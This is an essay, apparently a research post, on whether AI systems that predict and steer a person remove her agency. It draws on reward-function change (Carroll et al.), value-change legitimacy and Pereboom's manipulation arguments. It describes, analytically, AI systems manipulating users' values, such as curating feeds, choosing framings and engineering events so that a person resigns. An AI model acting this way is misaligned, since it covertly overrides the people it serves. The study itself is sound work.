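A commenter on *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* doubted that a superintelligence would be as unhelpful as the title suggests. To help someone find a good spouse, the commenter suggested, it might hack a suitable stranger's self-driving car to make it bump into theirs when both people were ready to meet someone. The author could answer that each of them would still have to decide whether to marry. But the superintelligence would have chosen whom they were deciding about, which may matter more than any advice.

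### Choosing which histories to remove

Someone has to decide which histories are pathological, and this seems to require the idea of legitimacy that the collection of histories was meant to explain. One proposed answer is that the person should mostly decide this herself, from within the histories. The versions of Mara in the histories that are kept would then have to sort the histories the same way. Such a sorting would be a fixed point, like a forecast that comes true when someone announces it.

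There may be more than one fixed point. Suppose that in half of the histories Mara lives among people who argue with her, and in the other half she joins a community that teaches her to trust its leader. The arguing Maras would remove the histories with the leader, because his community punishes doubt. The trusting Maras would remove the other histories, because they think doubt has corrupted her in them. Each group would keep only its own histories, so asking the Maras cannot determine which half to keep.

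The author could start with histories that almost anyone would accept as legitimate, and let the versions of Mara in those histories judge the others. This is sensible, and people do something similar when they check a doubtful memory against ones they trust. But choosing the starting histories relies on a view of legitimacy that did not come from Mara, so this only reduces the circularity.

*On the limits of idealized values* finds circularity in the related view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. It also questions whether this view can supply an authoritative standard, at least without strong empirical assumptions. For Mara's histories, the most important assumption would be that they largely agree.

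### Histories that end in conflicting values

In some histories Mara may come to care most about her evenings, and in others she may find that she loves demanding work. The two posts express the hope that different paths of reflection will not diverge chaotically, but acknowledge that a person may have coherent values only within clusters of similar paths.

One response is to count only the decisions on which all the clusters agree. That might protect Mara from a system that steers her toward cruelty, but it doesn't settle whether she would have left her job. Taking a majority instead requires a way to count histories. If we split every history in which she leaves into one where it rains that day and one where it doesn't, we double the number of those histories without changing anything about her. So the histories need weights, and Mara's way of responding doesn't determine them.

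Another response is that both futures are legitimately hers. This is more plausible, since people often could have lived in several ways without betraying themselves, and it lets Mara decide what kind of person to become rather than discover it. But it also leaves room for steering. Suppose in one legitimate history her sister happens to call on a bad day at work, and Mara ends up leaving. A system set up to get her to leave could arrange for the call to come that day. Nothing in the call is pathological, so the test can rule this out only if it also covers why this history came about rather than another.

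### Whether a manipulated person is absent

The author would exclude many cases of steering by saying that a strongly manipulated person is no longer present. This claim is most plausible when someone has completely rewritten the person's brain, and less plausible for a cult leader's follower, who, as a commenter pointed out, can stop obeying.

Suppose Mara joins a cult, does whatever its leader says for five years, and then leaves. If she was absent during that time, it is hard to explain who decided to leave. If she was present enough to decide that, she was probably also present the week before, when she was still obeying. Her friends may say they have "got her back", but they will also expect her to remember those years and perhaps to apologise for some of the letters she wrote.

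In another comment, the author gives a milder description, comparing someone who follows outside instructions to a program that runs other programs inside itself, which may damage its later development. This fits the follower better because it allows her to be present even though much of her thinking comes from the leader. But the author used her absence to explain why her obedience is not a counterexample to the claim that people's decisions remain theirs, and that explanation fails if she is present.

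The same commenter asked whether a person who parrots a superintelligence would reappear if it suddenly vanished. A practical test would be to remove the influence and see whether the person's old ways of judging return. If they do, they were probably never completely gone. If they don't, the person may have been replaced or may just have changed. An adult who moves away from her parents does not go back to thinking like a child, but people still consider her the same person.

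It seems better to say that the cult weakened Mara's control over her decisions, and to call her absent only if hardly anything remains of her memories, values and ways of responding. Whether she is absent then doesn't depend on how strong the manipulation was, so a system could manipulate her very strongly while she was still there.

### Earlier and later values

If Mara is still present but her values have changed, her answer to whether the change was acceptable may depend on when someone asks her. Suppose she rates staying and leaving both before and after a system influences her.

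| | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the influence | 10 | 4 |
| After the influence | 2 | 12 |

The influence made her give up a 10 for a 4 by her earlier ratings, but it spared her a 2 and gave her a 12 by her later ones. *Choosing for changing selves I* raises the same puzzle about becoming a parent, since a person who expects that having a child will change her values has to decide whether to choose by her present values or her later ones.

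Asking whether Mara is satisfied with the result does not help, because she will be glad whether the system leaves her alone and she stays, or it influences her and she leaves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that letting people judge their own choices gives no unique answer for experiences that transform them, because they might be happy either way.

The higher score, 12 rather than 10, doesn't help either, because the influence may have made Mara a more generous rater without making her better off. Even if both scores use the same scale, the higher one shows at most that she is better satisfied, and someone could make her so by altering her brain.

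This puzzle is much easier to resolve if the change is brief. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used an AI as a thinking partner. The AI didn't name any values or argue for a position, yet people's stated priorities shifted in a consistent direction, then moved back by the next task. If Mara resigned during such a shift, her decision would conflict with the values she held both the day before and the day after.

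Lasting changes in a person's values are a harder case, because she may never again hold the values that would lead her to object. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral values in a chosen direction and that the shifts persisted.

### Eight ways to count changing values

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this conflict mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, an AI chooses actions to maximise a fixed reward that represents what a person wants. In theirs, an action can change the person's "cognitive state" as well as the world, and each cognitive state has its own reward. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to all the rewards the person could come to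 have.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three, so it will convert him over any period of three or more steps.

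Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which ratings count. To apply them to Mara, we can treat her ratings as points per year over five years. If the system does nothing, she stays in her job and keeps her old ratings. If it steers her, she resigns at once, and her ratings change after a year in her new job.

| Which ratings count | Staying | Leaving | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
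| Her initial ratings | 50 | 20 | Nothing |
| Her ratings each year | 50 | 4 + (4 × 12) = 52 | Steer her |
| Her final ratings | 50 | 60 | Steer her |
| The ratings she would have had without the system | 50 | 20 | Nothing |
| Her ratings each year, if the system may not change them | 50 | Not allowed | Nothing |
| Her ratings in the first year only | 10 | 4 | Nothing |
| One set that the designer considers correct | 50 (old) or 10 (new) | 20 (old) or 60 (new) | Depends on the set |
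| All possible ratings, none of which may lose | 50 (old), 10 (new) | 20 (old), 60 (new) | Nothing |

Most of these rules protect Mara from the system, but several would also stop a good teacher from influencing her. If she hated mathematics and a tutor could help her to love it, a rule based on her initial ratings might forbid the lessons. Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the last rule, which allows influence only if the result rates at least as well as doing nothing on every set of ratings. They admit that in many situations this rule would not allow the AI to do anything.

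Relying on someone's earlier values does not even guarantee that the person will keep them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. The AI will keep him writing poetry anyway, because his earlier self wanted to be a poet.

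The rule that uses the ratings Mara would have had without the AI is closest to the collection of histories. It is much simpler, since it removes only the AI and leaves everything else to happen as it would have. But her life without the AI might have included a cult, and the rule would then use ratings the cult had shaped. It also rules out the AI helping her develop better values than she would have reached without it.

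None of the eight rules can distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones using the numbers alone. Mara's ratings could change from 10 and 4 to 2 and 12 because she spends a year helping her sister with a new baby and finds that her job matters less to her, or because a system keeps her short of sleep and shows her articles about burnout until she can't bear the office. As Carroll and colleagues point out about Bob, a different story with the same mathematics can make the same influence look desirable.

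### Judging how the values changed

The two stories differ in how Mara's values changed. Nora Ammann's *1. Premise one* (2023) begins from the claim that human values are malleable. The series it belongs to, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. By that standard, an AI that froze Mara's values at 10 and 4 would fail, and so would one that manipulated her.

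Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by its process, not by whether the new values are good. The main criteria are how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, someone who suspects that he is missing something in jazz might direct his own change by going to concerts for weeks until he loves it. Someone else might come to love jazz without directing the change, because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.

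Ammann leaves a third case undecided, in which a recommendation system shows someone video after video about jazz until they become obsessed with it. Nobody coerced this person, but they did not set out to change, and the system may have made it harder for them to stop and think.

A commenter objected that some good changes can't be interrupted safely, much as someone crossing a hanging bridge may be unable to stop halfway. Ammann accepted that the test would sometimes forbid improvements, including a button that made everyone peaceful, but thought that giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes. This position is reasonable when a stranger presses the button, but less convincing when someone freely chooses an irreversible change for herself. Ammann's emphasis on self-direction could allow for such a choice.

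*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, deducts points when an assistant steers users away from values they have stated, even by offering counterarguments they did not ask for. Using the earlier values as the standard would discourage an assistant from manipulating Mara, but also from questioning her if she said she valued obedience to her cult leader above everything else.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, uses the later values instead. Its scoring guide counts a change as a distortion of someone's values only if the user blames the AI for a regret or a sense of no longer being themselves. A new position that fits the user's deeper commitments counts as legitimate development. This avoids treating every change of mind as a distortion, but a system that took Mara from 10 and 4 to 2 and 12 would leave her with nothing to regret, so the guide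 would detect less distortion the more completely the system changed her values.

It is also hard to tell a real change from an unsteady answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that people's moral choices may shift because they are forming clearer views or because their answers are partly random. An AI should follow the later choices in the first case and treat the variation as noise in the second. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that asking about preferences helps to create them. People like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. So even Mara's first ratings may reflect the wording of the question.

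Kanwal and Tran want AI developers to govern how preferences change, so that people's values stay coherent, well informed and protected from manipulation, and people endorse them on reflection. This goes beyond satisfying whatever someone wants at the moment, which matters because a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, as Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. But relying on what people endorse on reflection raises the earlier problem again if the system has also influenced the values they reflect with.

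*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* suggests assessing what people will still be able to do and choose separately from what they intend now. For Mara, this would mean asking whether she could still change her mind again, return to her old profession and find people who disagree with her. The answers don't depend on whether she currently rates leaving at 4 or 12, although someone must still decide which abilities matter.

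Ammann's condition that a person can stop or redirect the process is similar, but it is hard to apply when the system has an exact model of the person. Mara can close the feed at any time, but the system has discarded every list that would lead her to do so. If "can stop" means only that nothing prevents her, she meets the condition. If it means that she would stop on discovering a good reason, whether she meets it depends on whether the lists the system shows her ever allow her to discover one.

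## Whether being directed by another agent differs from being caused to act

The comparison with physical law did not settle whether Mara is still an agent when one cause of her action is someone with a plan. Most people feel that a plan matters a great deal. They would worry if a stranger controlled the chemistry of their neurons, even though the chemistry itself doesn't worry them. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that anyone has free will, argues that the stranger's control makes no difference, at least to whether people deserve blame.

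### Four cases of Professor Plum

Pereboom tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson, 2015) quotes Pereboom's 2001 versions of them.

1. The button: neuroscientists created Plum and can manipulate his brain by a kind of radio. They press a series of buttons just before he thinks about his situation, which makes his reasoning selfish, and he kills White.
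2. The program: neuroscientists created Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way, which leads him to kill White in the circumstances he now faces.
3. The upbringing: Plum is an ordinary human being whose home and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. The ordinary case: Plum grew up normally in a world where determinism is true. He is exactly as selfish as in the other stories, and he kills White for the same reasons.

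In each of Pereboom's cases, Plum passes the structural tests of Frankfurt and of Fischer and Ravizza. He also acts in character and usually follows moral reasons when the selfish reasons against them are weaker.

1. Plum is not morally responsible for the murder in the button case.
2. No difference between neighbouring cases can explain why he would be responsible in one but not in the other.
3. So he is not responsible in the ordinary case either.

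If the argument works, compatibilism is false, because Plum in the ordinary case could be anyone in a deterministic world. Here, a wrongdoer is "responsible" only if he deserves blame simply because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming him would do any good.

The obvious objection is that other people made Plum the way he is in the first three stories, but nobody did in the ordinary case. Pereboom replies with a machine that forms by chance, without a designer, and puts Plum in the same states as the neuroscientists did. He thinks we would excuse Plum just as readily. A compatibilist could add a rule that nobody is responsible when a person or a machine manipulates them, but Pereboom calls this ad hoc because its only merit is giving compatibilists the answer they want. He thinks a better explanation of why Plum isn't responsible is that his decision results from causes that trace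 back to things beyond his control, which is also true in the ordinary case.

Matheson regards the machine as a fifth case that is pivotal to the argument. William Lycan had suggested that in such stories we object to one person becoming another's puppet. Matt King argued that our reaction comes from the manipulation, so we can't draw conclusions from it about people who haven't been manipulated. The machine case is meant to answer both of them. But the machine still interferes with Plum's brain, even though nobody is manipulating him. We might excuse Plum because something disrupted his brain just before he acted, as a seizure might, rather than because his decision had causes beyond his control.

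### The goddess and the zygote

Mele's zygote argument avoids this problem, because nothing interferes with the person after conception. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and present state. She assembles a zygote in a woman because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will perform an act that brings about something she wants. Ernie grows up mentally healthy, has excellent self-control, and performs the act because he has thought about it rationally and judged it best. According to the argument, Ernie is not free, and nobody else in a deterministic universe differs from him in a way that matters to freedom.

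Many people will not find it obvious that Ernie lacks freedom. Fischer (2011), in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, imagines an ordinary couple who conceive Ernie with equally specific intentions about what he will do. Their intentions seem irrelevant to whether he is responsible for what he does as an adult. Kearns (2012), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, examines four ways of understanding Mele's argument and concludes that none threatens compatibilism.

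Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, objects on logical grounds that the two premises would show only that no one is free if determinism is true, not that determinism is what takes freedom away. Both premises would still be true if freedom were impossible in every universe, deterministic or not.

### The same series in opposite directions

The argument that finer modelling changes nothing essential uses much the same series of cases as Pereboom's argument, but in the opposite order. It starts with shoppers, children and viewers, who are agents although other people influence them, and concludes that someone under exact control is an agent too. Pereboom starts with the person under exact control, who is not responsible, and concludes that nobody is. Both arguments depend on the claim that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next.

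Logic alone cannot decide between the two directions of argument, just as it cannot settle the reversed argument that someone who shares Skinner's outlook could make. Defenders of each direction start from the case they find clearest.

In Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, Frazier, the founder of a community, has its members taught from childhood to want only what they can have. They can therefore do whatever they choose, and he calls the community the freest place on earth. McKenna (2014) recounts in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* that Robert Kane used the same community to argue against Frankfurt. Its members are content with their desires and pass Frankfurt's test easily, but Kane thinks that their purposes come from the people who conditioned them and so are not their own.

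However, the argument about finer modelling is about agency, while Pereboom's is about responsibility. Pereboom grants that Plum acts intentionally in all four cases. He has to, because if Plum were not acting at all, that alone would explain why we excuse him, and the explanation would not apply to ordinary people.

One can therefore accept both that Mara is an agent, however finely a system controls her, and that nobody, including her, deserves blame. This is close to Pereboom's own position. According to *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he thinks that giving up belief in free will would not devastate our ideas of agency and morality, and might even be beneficial. So even if his argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence could take away Mara's agency.

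If Kane's claim about ownership applied to everyone, the feed couldn't take ownership away from Mara, because she would never have had it. So someone who objects to the feed for Kane's reason must find a relevant difference somewhere in the series.

The objection about degree to the argument from finer modelling may also apply to Pereboom. He says the differences between neighbouring cases are irrelevant, not merely small, but on Haji's standard for upbringing they could be small and still relevant. A Plum trained by his community had years in which he might have come to question his selfishness, while a Plum whose reasoning changed at the press of a button had almost no time. If differences like this add up, Plum could be fully responsible in the ordinary case and not at all responsible in the button case.

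### Accepting that a manipulated person can be responsible

*A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Michael McKenna, 2008) divides replies to arguments like Pereboom's into two kinds. A hard-line reply rejects the premise that the manipulated person is not responsible. A soft-line reply accepts that premise but argues that manipulation differs from ordinary causes in a relevant way.

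McKenna recommends the hard line because he thinks a soft line only delays the problem. An opponent can rewrite the story to remove any difference a compatibilist points to. To rule this out, the compatibilist would have to show that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to do that.

McKenna then goes through Plum's cases backwards. In the ordinary case, Plum can feel remorse, pride, gratitude and resentment, and we can suppose that he had a rich moral upbringing. People who have not yet taken a side should find it an open question whether he is responsible. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it should be an open question in the button case too. McKenna says he only has to cast doubt on the premise that the manipulated Plum is not responsible, without showing that he is, because Pereboom is the one trying to prove something.

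Pereboom answered that an open-minded person should let clear cases settle unclear ones. If Plum is clearly not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him, and the ordinary case is relevantly similar, then we should conclude that he is not responsible in the ordinary case either.

McKenna concedes that the button case counts against compatibilism but thinks that other cases support it. Nomy Arpaly points out that a religious conversion, the birth of a child or a change in hormones can transform a person suddenly, and we still hold that person responsible. McKenna adds the example of a woman who watched a parent suffer through chemotherapy when she was a child. She came to believe that life should not be wasted, and she regards this history as a source of her freedom. He also trusts judgements about familiar cases more, because people learned to use the idea of responsibility in a world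 without manipulative neuroscientists.

This seems a fair reason to be cautious about Plum. It applies equally to anyone who feels sure whether Mara is responsible in the feed version, because nobody has learned to judge people whom a system models exactly.

Sofia Jeppsson defends the hard line with examples from fiction. The holographic doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* acts as he does because of his program and experiences. In one episode he wonders whether he deserves praise for saving a man's life, and Jeppsson thinks he does. Pereboom's brief description makes Plum look like a sophisticated vending machine, whereas viewers have followed the doctor's decisions from his own point of view.

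Jeppsson argues that the viewers' perspective is the right one for judging responsibility. If Plum learned about his program while deciding whether to kill White, the knowledge wouldn't help him decide, because sparing her would be as much a result of the program as killing her. He would still have to weigh the money against the wrongness of murder. We usually have to think about other people in the same way. If a colleague asks whether to have lunch at the Indian or the Thai restaurant, we can't answer by thinking about what will cause his choice. Jeppsson argues only that the intuition that Plum is not responsible disappears when we look at him from this perspective, and she doesn't claim to prove that people are responsible.

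Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, objects that the facts about Plum's brain are as true as the facts about his reasons, and that his own perspective may mislead him. If a scientist stimulated Plum's brain to make him think he was walking on a beach, we would trust the outside view that he is in an operating chair. The comparison holds only in part, because Plum's belief that he is on a beach is false, whereas in the murder case he does have selfish reasons and acts on them. The outside view corrects his belief about what made those reasons strong, but it does not show that he lacks them.

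In a more troubling example from Moore, a casting agent will give an actress a part only if she sleeps with him. While she hesitates, he slips a pill into her drink that slightly strengthens her desire for the job, and she agrees. She meets the structural conditions, but it is hard to believe that she freely consented. A hard-liner could reply that valid consent requires more than responsibility does. Still, the pill changes her very little, so the example counts against the idea that only large alterations matter. Someone who made Mara value her evenings slightly more, just enough to change her decision, would be doing much the same to her.

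### Whether less blame is enough

Patrick Todd thinks that opponents of compatibilism have given themselves too hard a task. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether manipulation removes an agent's blameworthiness entirely, but Todd argues that any reduction is a serious problem for compatibilists. Suppose someone sees Plum murder White and, knowing nothing about the neuroscientists who programmed Plum at the start of his life, rates his blameworthiness at 7 out of 10. If she lowers her rating to 4 when she learns what they did, that drop is enough for Todd's argument.

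Todd's reasoning assumes that the program case and the ordinary case have no relevant difference. If so, whatever reduces Plum's blame in the first must reduce it in the second, and determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. Compatibilists then have to explain why determinism reduces blame without removing it. They can't answer that our characters are partly the result of things beyond our control, because under determinism they are entirely the result of such things. They could instead insist that the rating should stay at 7, but Todd finds that very hard to believe.

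McKenna accepts that manipulation may reduce blame but denies that this settles the dispute. A compatibilist could also question Todd's assumption by suggesting that the witness lowers her rating because she now blames the neuroscientists for part of what happened. This would not justify a lower rating in the ordinary case, where there is nobody else to blame. But blame may not divide in this way. In Frankfurt's example, two people who flick separate switches are each fully responsible for the light, so the witness could blame the neuroscientists severely and keep Plum's rating at 7. Todd's argument is strongest against compatibilists who share the witness's reaction and see no relevant difference between the cases.

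### Looking for a relevant difference

Moore describes several proposed differences between manipulation and determinism, and how critics have replied. Some philosophers say that manipulation involves another agent, and critics respond with cases in which a machine or an electromagnetic field replaces the manipulator. Others say that the manipulated Plum did not form his character over a long period, and critics point to the program case and to Ernie. Others say that manipulation singles out one person, whereas determinism applies to everyone, and critics imagine billions of manipulators, each assigned to a different person. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the difference in the causal source of the action.

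Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, argues that the original button case is ambiguous about who controls Plum. The neuroscientists directly produce his every state from moment to moment, yet he is also supposed to regulate his own behaviour. If Plum keeps control, their activity gives us no reason to excuse him. If they have control, we should excuse him, but only because he can't regulate what he does. Ordinary people can regulate their behaviour even under determinism, so the excuse does not extend to them.

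In response, Pereboom changed the story so that the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes him more selfish than he would have been. He would not have killed White otherwise, but his reasoning then proceeds on its own. Pereboom compares this with hearing that the home team has lost, which can make people less charitable for a while without stopping them from acting intentionally. Matheson thinks that the original story was defensible and that the change weakens the argument. The new Plum is more clearly an agent, but it is less obvious that he should escape blame.

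### Actions that have the wrong kind of cause

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) argues that even in the newer story Plum does not act intentionally when he decides. If this is right, Pereboom can't use the button case as he wants to, and the argument that finer modelling changes nothing essential is also doubtful, at least for manipulation of this kind.

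Buckareff starts from the causal theory of action, on which something a person does is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a belief and a desire, explain it and cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" are needed to exclude cases like one described by Donald Davidson. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the movement they give him a reason to make, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance because the mental states cause the movement in the wrong way.

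In Christopher Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist can tell from someone's brain what that person intends to do, and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to do it. Suppose Mara intends to raise her hand, and he detects this and stimulates her brain so that her hand goes up. Her intention is one of the causes of the movement, but the movement happens only because he decided to produce it. John Bishop argues that even if the neurophysiologist adopts a policy of matching her intentions, how her body moves is still up to him. Bishop calls such cases "heteromesial", meaning that the causal chain from intention to behaviour includes the intentional actions of a second agent.

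This affects the claim in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that a system could carry out someone's decision for her. The claim seems right about the assistant who posts Mara's letter, because people often act through others. But Mara normally raises her hand herself. If a system read her intentions and moved her hand, the movement might match what she decided and still not be her own action.

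### Why Plum may not be making a decision

Buckareff argues that the button case has the same structure as Peacocke's example.

| Peacocke's neurophysiologist | Pereboom's neuroscientists |
|---|---|
| A person intends to make a movement. | Plum intends to decide whether to kill White. |
| The neurophysiologist intends the person to make that movement. | The neuroscientists intend Plum to form the intention to kill her. |
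| He stimulates the person's motor cortex, knowing that the movement will follow. | They make Plum strongly inclined to reason selfishly, knowing that the intention will follow. |
| The person makes the movement. | Plum forms the intention to kill White. |

Buckareff concludes that if the movement in Peacocke's example is not an intentional action, then Plum does not intentionally decide to kill White. Plum is not responsible, because he has not exercised agency at all. This is no reason to excuse people whose decisions merely have deterministic causes.

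This rests on a general account of what it takes to exercise agency. A person must form an intention in response to reasons, without someone else producing it, and then guide the process until she has carried the intention out. Plum meets the first requirement because he sets out to make up his own mind, but he fails the second because the neuroscientists guide the process to the result they want.

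Buckareff thinks the manipulators' involvement changes the kind of process that occurs. If someone swallows poison and then receives an antidote, the process becomes a failed attempt at poisoning. Determinism does not change the process in this way, because it adds no new participant and only makes each step necessary given the one before. Even if the button had only made the murder more likely, Buckareff would still deny that Plum was exercising agency.

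One objection is that the two agents' intentions match in Peacocke's example but not in Plum's, since Plum intends only to make up his mind. Buckareff responds with an example in which Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, while a neuroscientist intends to make her give to some famine charity and ensures that she does. Their intentions differ, but Buckareff thinks Maria's intention still leads to her gift by a deviant route.

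A more serious objection is that the neuroscientists contribute only part of the cause, whereas Peacocke's neurophysiologist controls the whole movement. Buckareff replies that the neuroscientists prevent Plum from coming to any other decision, so the outcome is up to them. This does not fully answer the objection, because Peacocke's neurophysiologist replaces the usual link between an intention and a movement, while Plum still weighs his reasons, even if one counts for more than it would have without the neuroscientists. Someone who thinks that deciding consists in weighing reasons can say that Plum decides and that the neuroscientists have influenced how he does so.

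Moore tries to close this gap with an example, although he aims it at the hard line. A scientist first makes Plum's arm shoot White when Plum has no wish to kill her, and everyone agrees that Plum is not responsible. The scientist then intervenes progressively earlier in the chain of causes, eventually in Plum's brain. Moore thinks Plum remains just as blameless. However, at some point the scientist stops bypassing Plum's reasons and starts working through them, and for many compatibilists no difference could matter more.

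Buckareff considers a prosthetic device that replaces damaged tissue in Plum's brain and enables him to make decisions. He accepts that Plum exercises agency with its help, because the device has no aim of its own and has become a working part of him. He says that if the neuroscientists had pledged always to help Plum achieve his own goals, they would resemble the device and share responsibility with him. In his view, Plum lacks agency because they use him for their own goals. This makes the purpose of the intervention as important as the method. However, a pledge to serve someone's goals differs only slightly from the neurophysiologist's policy of matching intentions, which Bishop thought was not enough.

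An opponent might accept all this and conclude that determinism removes agency too. Helen Steward holds that acting means settling what will happen, and that under determinism everything is already settled. Buckareff does not argue against her, since he and Pereboom both assume that agency is compatible with determinism.

### How far this applies to Mara

Buckareff limits his conclusion to direct manipulation. He takes no position on the program case, the upbringing case or Ernie's case, though he has some sympathy with both the soft line and the hard line on them. He admits that Pereboom could restart the argument from the program case, but thinks that most of the argument's intuitive force comes from the button case.

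His argument applies to the alteration, out of the four versions of Mara's case, and most clearly if someone acts on her brain while she is making up her mind. If that person instead gives her the desire overnight and then leaves her alone, she may deliberate unguided in the morning, and her situation is more like the program case. Even when the argument applies, it shows only that she did not make this decision intentionally. She is still an agent in the rest of her life, and perhaps also when she chooses the words of her letter.

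This conflicts with the adaptation test, under which the altered Mara was an agent if she still adjusted how she left. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the test is about what she can do with the desire she now has, while Buckareff asks who guided the process that led to her decision.

Pereboom's machine without a designer is a problem for Buckareff. Buckareff says a programmed device can undermine agency as a neuroscientist does, because it carries out its designer's intentions. That covers an AI system built for the purpose, whether or not the system has intentions of its own. But a machine that nobody designed carries out nobody's intentions. If it made Mara want to leave in exactly the same way, Buckareff would need a different reason to deny that she decided. Otherwise, he would have to say she acts when the machine changes her brain but not when a person does, although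 nothing about her is different.

His argument has less clear implications for the feed. He gives two reasons why news of the home team's defeat leaves a person's agency intact: the person is responding to something in the environment, and nobody is guiding the deliberation toward an outcome that they intend and know will follow. Only the first reason holds in the feed version. Mara responds to what she reads, but the system chose it to make her resign and knew that she would.

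Whether an outsider removes someone's agency seems to depend on the outsider's method as well as on intention and foresight. A parent may know exactly which promise will get a child to bed, but a child who goes to bed for a promised story is plainly acting for a goal. If intention and foresight were enough to remove agency, the parent would remove the child's, just as the feed would remove Mara's. The feed works through what Mara reads and how she reasons about it, so she remains an agent, and she uses her agency to do what the feed is steering her to do.

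## When an agent's choices serve someone else's goals

Someone can accept that Mara is still an agent in the feed version and still think something is wrong with it. A commenter on *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* granted that a person still decides for herself when a superintelligence knows what she will do in any context, but pointed out that the superintelligence can choose the context. If it never fails, she will keep pursuing her own goals while everything she does serves the superintelligence's. The commenter wrote that this "does not quite get me what I want from my free will", whereas the present world, which nobody has optimised in this way, does.

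The post's author replied that a superintelligence cannot take over a person's decisions, however well it can predict and determine what happens in the physical world. So the two agree about what a superintelligence could bring about, but disagree about how valuable it is to a person that the decision is still hers.

Another commenter thought the dispute was only about words. Someone who puts a kettle on a lit stove doesn't direct each exchange of heat inside it, but he clearly controls whether the water boils. Similarly, someone who can predict how Mara would respond to each thing she might read, and who chooses what she reads to get the response he wants, controls whether she resigns. That seems right, but Mara, unlike the water, has goals. Her case is troubling because someone is using her pursuit of them to achieve his own.

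### Ten framings of one decision

Suppose an influencer wants Mara to leave her job and can frame the decision in ten accurate ways. One framing begins with the evenings she has lost, another with the pension she would give up. She will read only one, and she would leave after reading any of three and stay after reading any of the others. The influencer also wants her to do four unrelated things, such as change her bank and cancel a holiday. Each of these has its own ten framings, three of which would work, and no choice affects the others.

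| How the influencer picks a framing | Chance that she leaves | Chance that he gets all five things | Chance that she leaves if he wants her to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 0.24% | 30% |
| With a model that finds a working framing four times in five | 80% | 33% | 20% |
| With an exact model | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The chance of getting all five things is the chance of getting one, raised to the fifth power, so 0.8 becomes 0.33. A modest advantage on one decision therefore becomes much larger over several, and the influencer with the four-in-five model is more than 130 times as likely to get all five things as the one who picks at random.

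Mara's response pattern is the same in every row. Her wish for free evenings explains why three of the framings work and seven don't, whoever chooses the framing. The last column shows that if the influencer picks at random, reversing his goal leaves her chance of leaving at 30%, so his goal explains nothing about what she does. If he has an exact model of her, reversing his goal lowers her chance of leaving from 100% to 0%. His goal then explains why she left rather than stayed, but only by way of her own.

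A defender of the argument that finer modelling changes nothing can reply that chance doesn't leave the decision to Mara either. If she leaves because she happened to read about her evenings first, she leaves by luck, and it is not obvious why luck should be better than somebody's plan. One answer is that luck isn't directed at any outcome. Over a hundred decisions like this one, random framings would lead her to leave or agree about 30 times, and her friends could tell from her record that she is usually reluctant. An influencer with an exact model could get her to agree all hundred times, and he could do the same with a woman who would agree after nine framings in ten, or after only one in ten. Each woman's reluctance would no longer affect what she does, unless she would refuse under every framing. This may be what the commenter would miss. When nobody is optimising people's choices, their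 inclinations affect how their lives go, even though luck affects each decision.

No existing influencer is close to the bottom row, because influencers today can shift a group's average opinion much more reliably than they can sway a specific person.

### Causing and controlling

Dennett's work on free will helps describe the difference between the rows. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a controller is something that wants the thing it controls to be in a certain state and can get it into that state. Mara's childhood helped cause her resignation, but it has no aim for her, doesn't monitor what she is doing and can't correct her if she wavers. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the point with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A drone's pilot controls it through what Dennett describes as feedback loops, receiving information and sending commands. Someone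 who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but can't control it after letting go. Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020) quotes him applying this to parents, whose children, once launched, are autonomous and no longer guided missiles.

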